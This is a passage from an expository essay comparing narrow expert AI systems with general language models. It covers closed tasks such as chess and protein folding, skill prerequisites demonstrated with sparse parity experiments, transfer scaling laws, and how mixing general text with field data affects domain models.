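All of these programs depend on a fixed input format, whether a board, a sequence of amino acids, a list of geometric facts or a coloured grid. In each case, somebody decided beforehand everything the input could contain. A program can do without common sense when its input never refers to everyday situations.

Expert systems in these fields also need plentiful data, or a way to generate it. Leela can play as many games as its developers have the computing power to run, and AlphaGeometry's engine can keep proving theorems. AlphaFold could not generate its data this way, so it relied on structures that biologists had spent decades collecting. Machine-learned weather models also learn from decades of recorded weather. They take in a grid of temperatures, pressures and winds and predict the next grid.

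The results can also be checked. A chess game ends in a win, loss or draw, a deduction engine can verify each step of a proof, an experiment can confirm a protein's shape, and a forecast can be compared with the weather that follows. These checks let training correct errors on a huge scale without an expert judging each answer, and they let people trust a program that can't explain its answers.

These three conditions make a task closed. As with MYCIN, people also supply most of the common sense by posing the problem and interpreting the answer. A biologist decides which protein is worth studying and what its shape implies for a new drug. Trinh and colleagues had to translate the olympiad problems into AlphaGeometry's formal language, which could express only 75% of the geometry problems they considered. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*,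 experts translated the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 Olympiad by hand for AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system.

None of these programs does a whole job, either. AlphaFold is expert at one task, which is less than being expert in structural biology. It does that task better than a structural biologist could, but it can't plan an experiment or notice that a sample is contaminated.

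Medicine contains some closed tasks. Heart traces, X-rays and the coded records that hospitals use to predict which patients will deteriorate all have fixed formats. Later tests can often confirm a diagnosis, but treatment is harder to check because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on a different drug. Hospitals have many records, but nobody can generate reliable new patients the way Leela generates games, because that would require an accurate simulation of the human body. Even with a model, someone still has to find out from the patient what the problem is.

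Law meets fewer of the conditions. Calculating tax from the numbered boxes on a return is a closed task, but contracts and witness statements can mention anything. Trinh and colleagues list what a field needs before others can apply their method to it, including a random generator of premises and an engine that derives correct conclusions from them. A program could invent legal disputes, but no engine can derive the right judgment in each one. Legal records are plentiful, but courts decide only the cases that people bring, and judges disagree, so the records don't supply verified answers as geometry does.

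Software is the closest fit of the three. A computer can run a program and test its output, and developers can generate new exercises with known answers. Programming contests meet nearly all the conditions because the organisers write a precise problem and a set of tests. Ordinary software work meets them only after somebody has done the same. For example, tests of the dentist's reminders would not cover the eight o'clock appointments if nobody had thought of them.

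So a narrow program could probably read heart traces, calculate taxes or solve well-specified programming exercises. These cases give much less reason to expect that a narrow program could do the whole job of a doctor, lawyer or software engineer.

### Where general models have caught up

Even on closed tasks, narrow systems have not always kept their lead, which in geometry lasted about 18 months. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) raised the share of Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 that the system could solve from 54% to 84%. Much of this gain came from a faster engine, a better search method and a richer formal language, but they also used Gemini, a general model, to translate problems from English. After seeing a few dozen translations by people, Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems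 that the formal language could express. Chervonyi and colleagues note that this translation is harder than translating between human languages because it requires background knowledge and often means reformulating the problem.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, including the geometry problem. Gemini read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so it didn't need people to do the translation that AlphaGeometry had required. A narrow system was therefore sufficient for olympiad geometry, as AlphaGeometry had shown, but not necessary.

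At least one general model has always outscored the Tiny Recursive Model on the ARC puzzles. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's own comparison, xAI's Grok 4 scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and a system built around Grok 4 reached 79.6% and 29.4%. General models have improved since those 2025 results. The Tiny Recursive Model's remaining advantage is its small size. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists Grok 4 at 1.7 trillion parameters, more than 200,000 times as many as the small model has.

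### Where specialists still lead

Chess is a field where expert systems need no language or common sense. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the programs Stockfish and Leela were rated 3652 and 3444 on a list of chess programs. The same paper says its authors knew of no language model that played at competition level by reasoning in words. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts Stockfish nearly 800 points above the highest rating of Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best human player ever. Programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, so the exact gap is uncertain, but Stockfish is clearly stronger.

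Superhuman chess takes little computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic researcher tunes chess software* describes how Nicholas Carlini got Stockfish to run on a 1995 computer with 64 megabytes of memory. With ten seconds per move, it reached a rating of about 3,100, about 300 points above Garry Kasparov's peak. Carlini had Claude, a general model, adapt the code, so general ability helped prepare Stockfish even though Stockfish doesn't need it to play.

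*When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026), which O'Reilly republished in August, uses chess to argue that companies should often choose small specialised models. Rosenblat trained a 15-million-parameter chess model on a Mac mini that correctly predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time. He mentions this only in a footnote and claims little for it. Predicting human moves is different from finding good ones, and the experiment did not measure how well the model played or compare it with a general model. Ruoss and colleagues provide much better evidence for his point. Their smallest network, with only 9 million parameters, solved 88.9% of the puzzles, while GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older general model from OpenAI, solved 66.5%.

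Rosenblat's article also lists small models that do better than large ones at searching the web or negotiating a salary. Those tasks use language, and he presents the models as examples of what fine-tuning can do, so their success still depends on earlier pretraining.

In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a chess model that combines the two approaches. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes how a network from Leela evaluates the board and a small language model reads the network's output, then writes a move and the reasons for it. Queen has a rating of 2697. Without the Leela network, the language model had a rating of 514 and lost all 32 of its games, which shows that Queen's chess ability comes from the network. The language model did badly partly because it had learned to rely on the network, so the result does not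 show how well a language model could learn chess by itself. The Leela network alone had a rating of 2987, so adding the language model let Queen explain its moves but lowered the rating by about 290 points.

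## Why some skills are hard to learn from narrow data alone

Chess positions were enough to train a grandmaster-level chess network, but another field's data may not be enough to train an expert model, even if there is a lot of it. Michaud and colleagues found one reason why narrow data might fail. Some skills have prerequisites, which are simpler skills without which a network learns the harder ones very slowly or not at all. A child who can't yet add will learn little from a book of long multiplication problems, however many it contains. If a field's data contains a hard skill but not its prerequisites, more of the same data may not help.

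### Parity and a task built from it

To test this, the researchers needed a task whose prerequisites they could add or take away. They built one out of parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. The input is a string of bits, each of them 0 or 1. Only $k$ of the positions count, and the network has to discover which ones. The label is 1 if an odd number of those positions hold a 1, and 0 otherwise:

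$$y=x_{i_1}\oplus x_{i_2}\oplus\cdots\oplus x_{i_k}$$

Here $i_1,\dots,i_k$ are the positions that count, and $\oplus$ adds two bits, except that $1\oplus 1$ is 0.

Their own task, compositional multitask sparse parity, puts several of these problems into one input. The string begins with $m$ control bits, and $n$ task bits follow. Each control bit $t$ has its own set $I_t$ of $k$ positions among the task bits, and no position belongs to two sets. When one control bit is on, the input is a simple subtask, and the label is the parity of the bits in that control bit's set. When several are on, the input is a composite, and the label is the parity of all the bits in all of their sets:

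$$y=\bigoplus_{i\in U}x_i,\qquad U=\bigcup_{t\,:\,c_t=1}I_t$$

where $c_t$ is the value of control bit $t$ and $x_i$ is the $i$-th task bit.

A small example has two control bits and four task bits, which are 1 0 1 1. The first control bit's set is positions 1 and 3, and the second's is positions 2 and 4.

| Control bits | Positions that count | Their values | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 1 and 3 | 1, 1 | 0 |
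| 0 1 | 2 and 4 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The last row has three ones, so its label is 1. Someone who had already solved the first two rows could combine those two labels instead of counting, since $0\oplus 1=1$.

### Two billion examples and no progress

The main experiment used 64 task bits and four control bits. Each control bit was assigned four task bits, so the composite subtask, with all four control bits switched on, depended on 16 task bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, on an equal mixture of the four simple subtasks and the composite. They then repeated the training with the composite alone.

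When training included the simple subtasks, 27 of the 40 networks learned the composite within 2 billion samples, typically within 200 million. None of the 40 trained on the composite alone had learned it after 2 billion samples. Composites made up only a fifth of the mixture, so if the totals include every kind of sample, a network that succeeded after 200 million had seen about 40 million composites. The networks trained on the composite alone had each seen 50 times as many without learning it.

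Parity is so hard to learn because a partial solution does no better than chance. Changing any one of the 16 bits flips the label, so a network that uses only 15 of them is still right only half the time. Training makes small changes that reduce the loss, but partial progress on parity barely reduces it.

The search is also vastly larger for the composite. The number of ways to choose the positions that count is

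$$\binom{64}{4}=635{,}376 \quad\text{for a simple subtask},\qquad \binom{64}{16}\approx 4.9\times 10^{14}\quad\text{for the composite},$$

which is almost 770 million times as many. This is back-of-the-envelope arithmetic and does not come from the paper. It is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a network doesn't check the sets one at a time. But it does show how much the simple subtasks could save. A network that has learned all four of them has four parities ready to combine, so the composite becomes a parity of 4 values instead of 16 bits.

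The composite examples contained enough information to solve the problem. A mathematician could use slightly more than 64 of them to set up simultaneous equations and work out the 16 positions exactly. The networks failed because they learn by making small improvements, and the composite examples gave them no way to approach the answer in small steps. Collecting more examples of the same kind would not fix this.

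Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four simple parities and the second combines them. If so, a network with only one hidden layer should find the composite harder. They trained such networks on the full mixture, including some with extra neurons to match the parameter count of the deeper networks:

| Network | Parameters | Learned the composite (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
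| Two hidden layers of 128 neurons | 25,602 | 27 |
| One hidden layer of 128 neurons | 9,090 | 19 |
| One hidden layer of 361 neurons | 25,633 | 16 |

The deeper networks also learned much faster, so the advantage probably comes from depth and not just from size.

But this explanation can't be complete. Networks with one hidden layer have no later layer in which to combine the simple parities, yet they too learned the composite sooner if their training data included the simple subtasks than if it had only composites. Michaud and colleagues call this intriguing but don't explain it.

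The simple subtasks may reveal which 16 of the 64 bits matter, which would help a network of any depth. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) describes a similar effect in ordinary parity. Some of its inputs were sparse, meaning that few of their bits differed from the rest, and others were dense. A network that trained on sparse inputs first could efficiently identify the positions that count, and it then learned the task in fewer steps than one that trained on the whole mixture from the start. For example, if a string contains a single 1, its label reveals whether that position counts, because the label is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

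### When the other skills are unrelated

The simple subtasks helped because they were parts of the composite. An earlier version of the task had no composites. Exactly one control bit was on in each input, so no subtask was part of another. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out how a simplified model learns this version. The proportion of skill $k$ that it has learned by time $T$ is

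$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S}=\frac{1}{1+A\,e^{-c\,p_k T}},$$

where $R_k$ is the strength of the skill, $S$ is its full strength, $p_k$ is the share of the training examples that belong to it, and $A$ and $c$ are positive constants. After adjusting one constant on a network that had a single skill to learn, Nam and colleagues could predict when a small network would learn each of five.

The other skills affect this formula only by taking up training examples. The formula therefore implies that a developer who wants only skill $k$ should train on it alone, because raising its share from a fifth to the whole makes learning five times as fast. But in Michaud and colleagues' task, the same change cut the success rate from 27 in 40 to zero. Training on other skills helps if the wanted skill builds on them and otherwise wastes time.

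### How much breadth the argument supports

Michaud and colleagues suggest that dynamics like those in their parity task may partly explain why large general models do so well at narrow, valuable tasks. But they describe the parity task as "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects as strong. They also point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad corpus of text.

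Even if real tasks behave like this, the experiment shows only that a model needs to learn a task's prerequisites, which is a much weaker claim than saying it needs to learn everything. The networks needed four particular subtasks of the composite task, but not parities of the other 48 bits or any unrelated knowledge. A developer who knew the prerequisites of medicine could in principle include those in the training data and leave out the rest.

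Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, reached a similar result for transformers, with proofs. Their task is a chain of look-ups. One of their illustrations is a prompt that says John plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday, then asks on what day John plays. The model has to take "quarterback" from the prompt, supply from memory that quarterbacks play football, and return to the prompt for the day. The mathematical version replaces these facts with permutations, which are ways of reordering $N$ items:

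$$f(\sigma,x)=(\sigma_k\circ\pi_k\circ\cdots\circ\sigma_1\circ\pi_1)(x)$$

The model starts from item $x$ and applies the permutations from right to left. The prompt supplies each $\sigma_i$, while each $\pi_i$ is a fixed fact that the model has to learn in training.

They proved that if the training data contains only the full $k$-step problems, a broad class of learning methods needs a number of examples or computing steps that grows exponentially with $k$. This class is a standard stand-in for the gradual training that neural networks use. As with parity, far fewer examples contain enough information to find the answer. When the data also includes chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $k$ steps, the growth becomes polynomial, which is far slower. This holds whether the easier chains come first or all the lengths are mixed from the start. The proofs cover a simplified transformer, but an experiment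 with a more standard one gave a consistent result. That model learned four-step chains from 100,000 examples split equally among one, two and four steps, but failed when it trained on four-step chains alone.

All the problems in that mixture came from the same task. The transformer needed easy problems as well as hard ones, but none from another field. The sparse strings that helped with ordinary parity also came from the same problem as the dense ones.

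This matters because a real collection of medical text, unlike the composite alone, contains first-year textbooks as well as difficult case reports. Even the case reports contain ordinary grammar, simple arithmetic and everyday events such as falls from ladders. A model trained only on medical text would therefore see many of the prerequisites of medicine. It might not see all of them, or see them often enough, but the parity experiment provides no evidence about that.

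Partial knowledge is also useful in most expert work. A model that has learned only that pinpoint pupils suggest poisoning will do better than chance on some emergency cases. Pretraining scores the model on every token, so when a case report includes the reasoning, the model gets feedback on each step. Feedback on intermediate steps can also make parity easier to learn. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which a transformer trained to predict the intermediate parities as well as the final one needed only a polynomial number of examples. Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer is closer to learning parity without the intermediate steps, because a model that gets nine out of ten steps right may score the same as one that gets none right. The case for learning simpler skills first is therefore probably stronger for this kind of reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

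How narrow a designed curriculum could be depends on how many prerequisites the target skill has. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) presents a mathematical model of language learning in which skills are arranged in levels. It assumes that a language model acquires an advanced skill only once it has all of that skill's prerequisites from the level below and has learned at least one relevant concept from text. If every skill had three prerequisites and the target skill had five levels beneath it, the target would depend on at most $3+9+27+81+243=363$ other skills. With ten prerequisites each, the limit would be 111,110. The true number would be smaller because skills share prerequisites. Nearly all of them would require reading, for example.

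Nobody knows the equivalent figures for medicine. For a closed task, such as reading heart traces, someone could probably write a complete list of the knowledge it requires. This is much harder for a chatbot that answers patients, because one message may involve a coach trip and the next fasting, night shifts or a broken lift. Each item is a modest piece of knowledge, but the list has no obvious end. Open-ended work may therefore need something close to general training, because nobody can say in advance which prerequisites it has.

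### Prerequisites in real text

Prerequisites are harder to find in real text than in strings of bits, because nobody can remove a skill from language as cleanly. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) proposed a measurable definition in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*. Skill A counts as a prerequisite of skill B if a model trained on an even mixture of the two needs no more examples in total to learn B than a model trained on B alone. The test is demanding in one respect, since only half of the mixture consists of examples of B. But A only has to help, and the model might learn B perfectly well without it.

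By this measure, they found that several skills had prerequisites. One such skill was writing questions in Spanish. One model devoted a quarter of its training to this task and the rest to writing English questions and answering questions in both languages. Its loss on Spanish question writing was 4.1% lower than that of a model trained only on that task. The improvement was larger for detecting whether a text supports or opposes something, where adding a task about matching texts cut the loss by 11%.

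Some links between skills were less intuitive. In three-digit addition, a model learned the ones digit in 32% fewer training steps when it was also learning the tens digit, even though the ones digit can be calculated without the tens. A teacher's list of prerequisites may therefore miss some of the skills that help a network learn.

Chen and colleagues then built Skill-It, a method that measures these links and keeps adjusting the training mixture. It gives more weight to skills the model hasn't learned yet and to the skills that support them. Skill-It increased the gains to 5.3% for Spanish questions and 13.6% for detecting opinions.

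These improvements are useful but much smaller than the difference between 27 networks and none. One reason may be that general pretraining had probably already given the models most of the prerequisites. The results show that related skills can make further training more efficient, but not whether a model could have learned to write Spanish questions without that broad earlier training.

The links also depended heavily on how the researchers divided the data. For each dataset, they drew a graph with an arrow wherever training on one group of examples helped with another. When they grouped Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks, by type of task, the graph had 42.7% of the possible arrows. When they grouped Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, by type of instruction, it had 97.4%, so almost every group helped with every other and there was little order to exploit.

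The legal result is the most relevant to expert models. When Chen and colleagues grouped the Pile of Law, a collection of legal documents, by source, only 3.9% of the possible arrows were present, meaning that training on one source usually did not help a model learn another more efficiently. This suggests that breadth within a field doesn't automatically help either. But a source, such as a set of tax court rulings, is not a skill, and the researchers did not test whether ordinary English helps a model learn law.

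Later work found that Skill-It was useful but not reliable. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, tested it on six combinations of sources, such as computer code, books and scientific papers, using models with 160 million parameters. Skill-It did better than using every source in equal amounts in five of the six combinations, by between 0.18 and 0.73 points of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It did worse by 0.55 points on the sixth, which combined code and web pages. No existing method beat equal amounts every time. The paper's own method, also called Aioli, re-estimates how the sources affect one another during training, and it beat equal amounts in all six, though by only 0.27 points on average. These comparisons test the choice of proportions more than whether a model can do without a source, because equal amounts would still include any source that was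 indispensable to the others, as the simple parities were to the composite.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) followed language models through pretraining to see which skills came first, which none of the work above did. Liu, Sun and colleagues used copies of models saved during training, from four families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each task, they recorded when a model first passed a fixed level of accuracy.

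The models learned skills in a similar order. Copying came first, then simple changes to words and letters, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and finally multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was 0.87 for two models trained on very different mixtures, one weighted towards code and the other towards ordinary language. The agreement was much weaker when Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed level.

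Composite tasks usually appeared no earlier than their component tasks (54 of 76 cases), but in 19 cases the composite appeared before one component, and in 3 it appeared before both. A skill can't appear before its strict prerequisites, so either some of the components were not prerequisites or the test missed them when they first appeared. All 3 cases in which the composite appeared before both components involved giving the first letter of a word, which suggests that something was odd about that task.

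The order in which skills usually appear doesn't prove that one depends on another either. Composite skills are harder than their parts, so they would tend to appear later even if learning the parts didn't help. Testing for dependence would require pretraining a model on text without the simple skill and checking whether the composite still appeared, as Michaud and colleagues did with parity. Liu and colleagues only observed models that others had trained without removing any skills from the data. Their tasks were also far simpler than the work of a doctor or lawyer.

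Designing a curriculum would require a reliable list of prerequisites, and researchers have not found an easy way to make one. *CurLL* (2025), a framework for testing how models learn in developmental stages, used a language model to label which skills depend on which. Some of the links were wrong, including one that connected an English skill from a later stage to a science skill from an earlier one. Skill-It measures the links, which is more trustworthy, but its full version compares every pair of skills, so 100 skills would need about 5,000 training runs for the pairs alone.

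With broad pretraining, nobody has to list the prerequisites for a skill. Wang and colleagues' transformer needed easy examples in its training mixture, but not in any particular order, and a large enough sample of human writing probably contains easy examples of almost everything. General models may be good at medicine partly because their training data includes prerequisites that no one would have thought to list.

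## What general text adds to a domain model's training

Real fields have no list of prerequisites, but researchers can measure how much general text helps a model in a given field. They train one model on the field's data alone and another on that data plus general text, then compare the two.

If a domain model does better when its training includes general text, there are at least three possible reasons. The general text may help because more data makes it harder for a network to memorise a small dataset. It may teach language, so that the model doesn't have to learn English grammar from, say, cardiology papers. Or it may teach facts and ways of reasoning that the field uses. The reason matters to anyone building a narrow expert, because almost any text could provide the extra data and simple stories might provide the grammar, but a model that needs facts and reasoning from outside its field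 has to be broader.

### How much Python English text can replace

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the benefit in units of data. They trained models on Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on 24 billion characters of text from the web, Wikipedia and books. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much more Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to predict code equally well. When Python was scarce, the answer followed a simple formula:

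$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\,\alpha}\,N^{\,\beta}$$

Here $D_T$ is the effective data transferred, the amount of Python that pretraining saved, and $D_F$ is the amount of Python in the fine-tuning data, both measured in characters. $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast the saving grows with data and model size, and $k$ is a constant. For text to Python, the fitted values were $k=1.9\times10^4$, $\alpha=0.18$ and $\beta=0.38$.

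Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, or roughly 10,000 lines. The formula gives

$$D_T = 1.9\times10^4\times(3\times10^5)^{0.18}\times(4\times10^7)^{0.38}\approx 1.4\times10^8.$$

That is about 140 million characters, or 475 times as much Python as the model received. In the measured curves for a model of this size, the multiple is closer to 1,000, so the formula underestimates it by a factor of about two here.

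The saving grows much more slowly than the dataset because $\alpha$ is far below 1. With ten times as much Python, $D_T$ rises by only half, to about 215 million characters, so it falls from 475 times the fine-tuning data to 72 times. Larger models gain more, with ten times the parameters multiplying $D_T$ by 2.4, about the same effect as a hundredfold increase in Python. Models trained from scratch on a small, fixed amount of Python eventually stopped improving as they got bigger, while pretrained models kept improving.

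The content of the general data also mattered. When half of it was code in languages other than Python, $k$ rose to $2.1\times10^5$ and $\alpha$ fell to 0.096. In the same example, the saving would be about 550 million characters, nearly four times the saving from text alone.

Web text contains some Python, so the models might simply have learned from that. Without any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on Python equal to 0.3% of their text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added that much real Python to the pretraining data. If the Python already in the web text had explained the whole effect, the amount of Python that pretraining was worth should have doubled, but it rose 4.5 times. They concluded that most of the benefit came from the text itself.

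The formula applies only when the field's data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most a tenth of what a model needs to come within about 1% of its best possible loss. When Python was plentiful, pretraining could make small models worse. Models with 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch on more than 100 million characters of Python. Small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the amount of Python that should have been enough. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because pretraining seems to leave the parameters in a state that is hard to change with later training. They did not try adjusting the training settings to fix this, and they say large models might behave differently.

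A later formula allows for a part of the field that general pretraining never teaches. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) gives the loss after $p$ steps of pretraining and fine-tuning on $f$ examples as

$$L(p,f)=\left(A\,p^{-a}+G\right)f^{-b}+E,$$

where $A$, $a$ and $b$ are positive constants and $E$ is the loss that no amount of training removes. As pretraining continues, the term $A\,p^{-a}$ shrinks towards zero but $G$, the transfer gap, stays the same. After that, only more examples from the field can reduce the loss. A developer could use $G$ to decide whether to pay for more medical data or for a more heavily pretrained base model.

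### Models that learned from one field alone

Biomedicine has so much text that, under the transfer law, a model may not need to train on general text first. Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* with PubMedBERT, which was later used to classify the medical exam questions described above. The model has 100 million parameters and was trained only on the abstracts of 14 million biomedical papers, about 3 billion words.

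PubMedBERT had an average score of 81.16 across 13 tasks, such as finding gene names in a sentence or deciding whether two drugs interact. BioBERT, a general model first trained on Wikipedia and books and then on biomedical papers, scored 80.34. RoBERTa, a general model trained on about eight times as much text as PubMedBERT, scored 76.46.

BioBERT was handicapped by its vocabulary, a list of tokens inherited from general text. It split "naloxone", the drug for opioid overdoses, into four meaningless pieces, while PubMedBERT had a single token for it. To remove this difference, Gu and colleagues trained another model with the biomedical vocabulary and the same total computing power as PubMedBERT, but started it on Wikipedia and books. It scored 80.03. A model trained with no general text and half the computing power scored 80.23, so starting on general text had not helped.

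It is less clear whether starting with general text did any harm. About 98% of PubMedBERT's 1.13-point lead over the matched model came from two very small tests, one with 140 questions and the other with 20 pairs of sentences. The two models were close on the other 11 tasks, and each won some. Gu and colleagues average several training runs for each test, but that doesn't make up for so few questions.

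The tasks were also simple. The models were fine-tuned separately for each task, which involved labeling text, rating how similar two sentences were, or answering yes, no or maybe. None of the tasks required answering a patient. PubMedBERT also learned English from the scientific abstracts it was trained on. Its success shows that a model can learn to process biomedical text without Wikipedia, but not that it can learn medicine without general knowledge. MedGemma and KMed-31B, which do write full answers, both started from existing models, though this may be partly because adapting a good model is cheaper than training a new one.

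OpenAI reported a similar result for code with Codex, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, a version of which ran GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) expected that starting from the general model GPT-3 would help, because the test problems describe the wanted program in English. Starting from GPT-3 made training faster but did not improve the final result. They suggest that their 159 gigabytes of Python may have been enough that the starting point no longer mattered, though they give no figures for the comparison.

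The transfer law gives a similar result, although this case is far outside the range for which Hernandez and colleagues fitted it. For a model with 12 billion parameters and over 100 billion characters of Python, the formula gives a benefit equivalent to about 13 billion more characters of Python, only about a tenth of what the model already had.

Meta's later result with Code Llama seems to point the other way, but the two findings may be compatible. According to *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024), Code Llama's developers found that, for a given budget, adapting the general model Llama 2 to code worked better than training the same design on code alone. If starting from a general model speeds up learning, the adapted model will be ahead when both stop at the same budget, even if the code-only model would eventually have caught up. The comparison also favors the adapted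 model if the budget leaves out the training of Llama 2.

### Does general text make a better programmer?

Alibaba's Qwen team ran a more detailed test for its coding model. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, compared three mixtures of code, general text and mathematics in a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Code, text and maths (%) | Common coding tests | BigCodeBench (coding) | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (many subjects) | Average of all seven scores |
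|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 23.8 | 42.8 | 37.3 |
| 85, 10, 5 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 48.9 |
| 70, 20, 10 | 48.3 | 38.3 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 55.0 |

The team chose the mixture with 70% code. Hui and colleagues say that it outperformed the mixtures with more code, and they suggest that text and mathematics may help with coding once there is enough of them. The overall average supports their choice, but the coding scores support it only in part. The 70% mixture was better at coding than the 85% mixture, yet the model that trained on code alone had the highest score in both coding columns. (The technical report prints its average as 31.3, but the seven scores average 37.3.)

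The code-only model may have been trained on general text before it was trained on code. Hui and colleagues say they built the finished models by continuing the pretraining of Qwen2.5, a general model, and the test models may have started the same way.

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by training six models from scratch, each with 470 million parameters, on 200 billion tokens each. Code made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the training data, and text made up the rest. Scores on coding tests rose steadily with the share of code, and the code-only model had 2.6 times the score of the model with 25% code.

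In the two experiments that report numbers, replacing code with text did not produce the best coding model. But the tests mostly involve writing short functions that match a precise description, which is the most narrowly defined part of a programmer's job. Python files also contain English in their comments, descriptions and function names, as Hernandez and colleagues point out, so a model trained only on code still learns to read some English.

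### Mixing a field's data into pretraining

More recent experiments mostly test when a field's data should enter training and how large its share should be. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) tested the usual practice of saving specialist data for the end. They worked at DatologyAI, which prepares training data for others and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

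Researchers chose three specialist datasets of about 300 million tokens each, one each of chemistry, mathematical proofs and music in symbolic notation. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, of which 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5% came from one of these datasets. At 5%, a model trained on the whole dataset about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same specialist data until it stopped improving.

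Early mixing helped in all three fields:

| Field | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The larger model in the last column had no specialist data until fine-tuning. A figure above 100% means the smaller model beat it. Accuracy rose by up to 6 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems and by up to 4 on a test of music theory, although the reductions in loss look small.

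With only 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, long pretraining repeated the data so often that the benefit of early mixing shrank or disappeared. For the 30-million-token set, adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better. The benefit also depends on how much of the field the general data already covers. In a separate test on English-to-Japanese translation, early mixing reduced the loss by about 2% when a tenth of the ordinary text was Japanese, and by about 5% when a thousandth was.

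These results support introducing specialist data earlier in training, but they are not evidence that a model could learn from that data alone. General text made up at least 95% of pretraining in the main experiment, and every model was trained on some.

Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which developers mix specialist data into general text. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) compared a mixture of 20% code and 80% web text with a complete switch to code, using models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. After fine-tuning on Python, the models that had kept the web text were better at predicting both code and ordinary text.

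The models that switched completely probably saw more code. They switched after 83 billion of 128 billion tokens, leaving up to 45 billion tokens for code, while the mixture started after 12.6 billion and included about 23 billion tokens of code. However, the mixture also started much earlier, and Liu and colleagues found that timing matters a great deal. Code can take up a large share of the data if it enters early but works better in a smaller share if it enters late. The mixture's advantage may therefore come partly from its early start and not from the web text.

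Other researchers have looked for the best number of times to repeat a small specialist dataset within general text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) used a formula to calculate that 35 repetitions would be best for a set of Wikipedia articles and 17 for a set of scientific papers. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the best number rises with model size when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed, and that it hardly depends on the amount of unique data.

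Formulas that predict a model's performance from its mix of training data could in principle show whether a field needs general text. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fits such a formula to small models, then uses it to predict the best mixture for a chosen field in models with up to 8 billion parameters. If the best mixture for medicine were 100% medical text, general text would add nothing at that model size and amount of training.

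In practice, developers often solve a different problem. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the most common rule for choosing the field's share $w$ in continued pretraining:

$$w^\star=\arg\min_{w}\ \ell_{\text{field}}(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{\ell_{\text{general}}(w)-\ell^{0}_{\text{general}}}{\ell^{0}_{\text{general}}}<T$$

Here $\ell_{\text{field}}$ and $\ell_{\text{general}}$ are the losses on the field's text and on general text, $\ell^{0}_{\text{general}}$ is the general loss at the start, and $T$ is the largest worsening that the developer will accept. A mixture chosen by this rule contains general text because the developer wants to keep the model's general abilities, which the field's work may not need. Hui and colleagues also say they included general text in Qwen2.5-Coder's training to preserve its general capabilities. We therefore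 can't infer from companies' training mixtures what an expert model needs.

### More data, better language or useful reasoning

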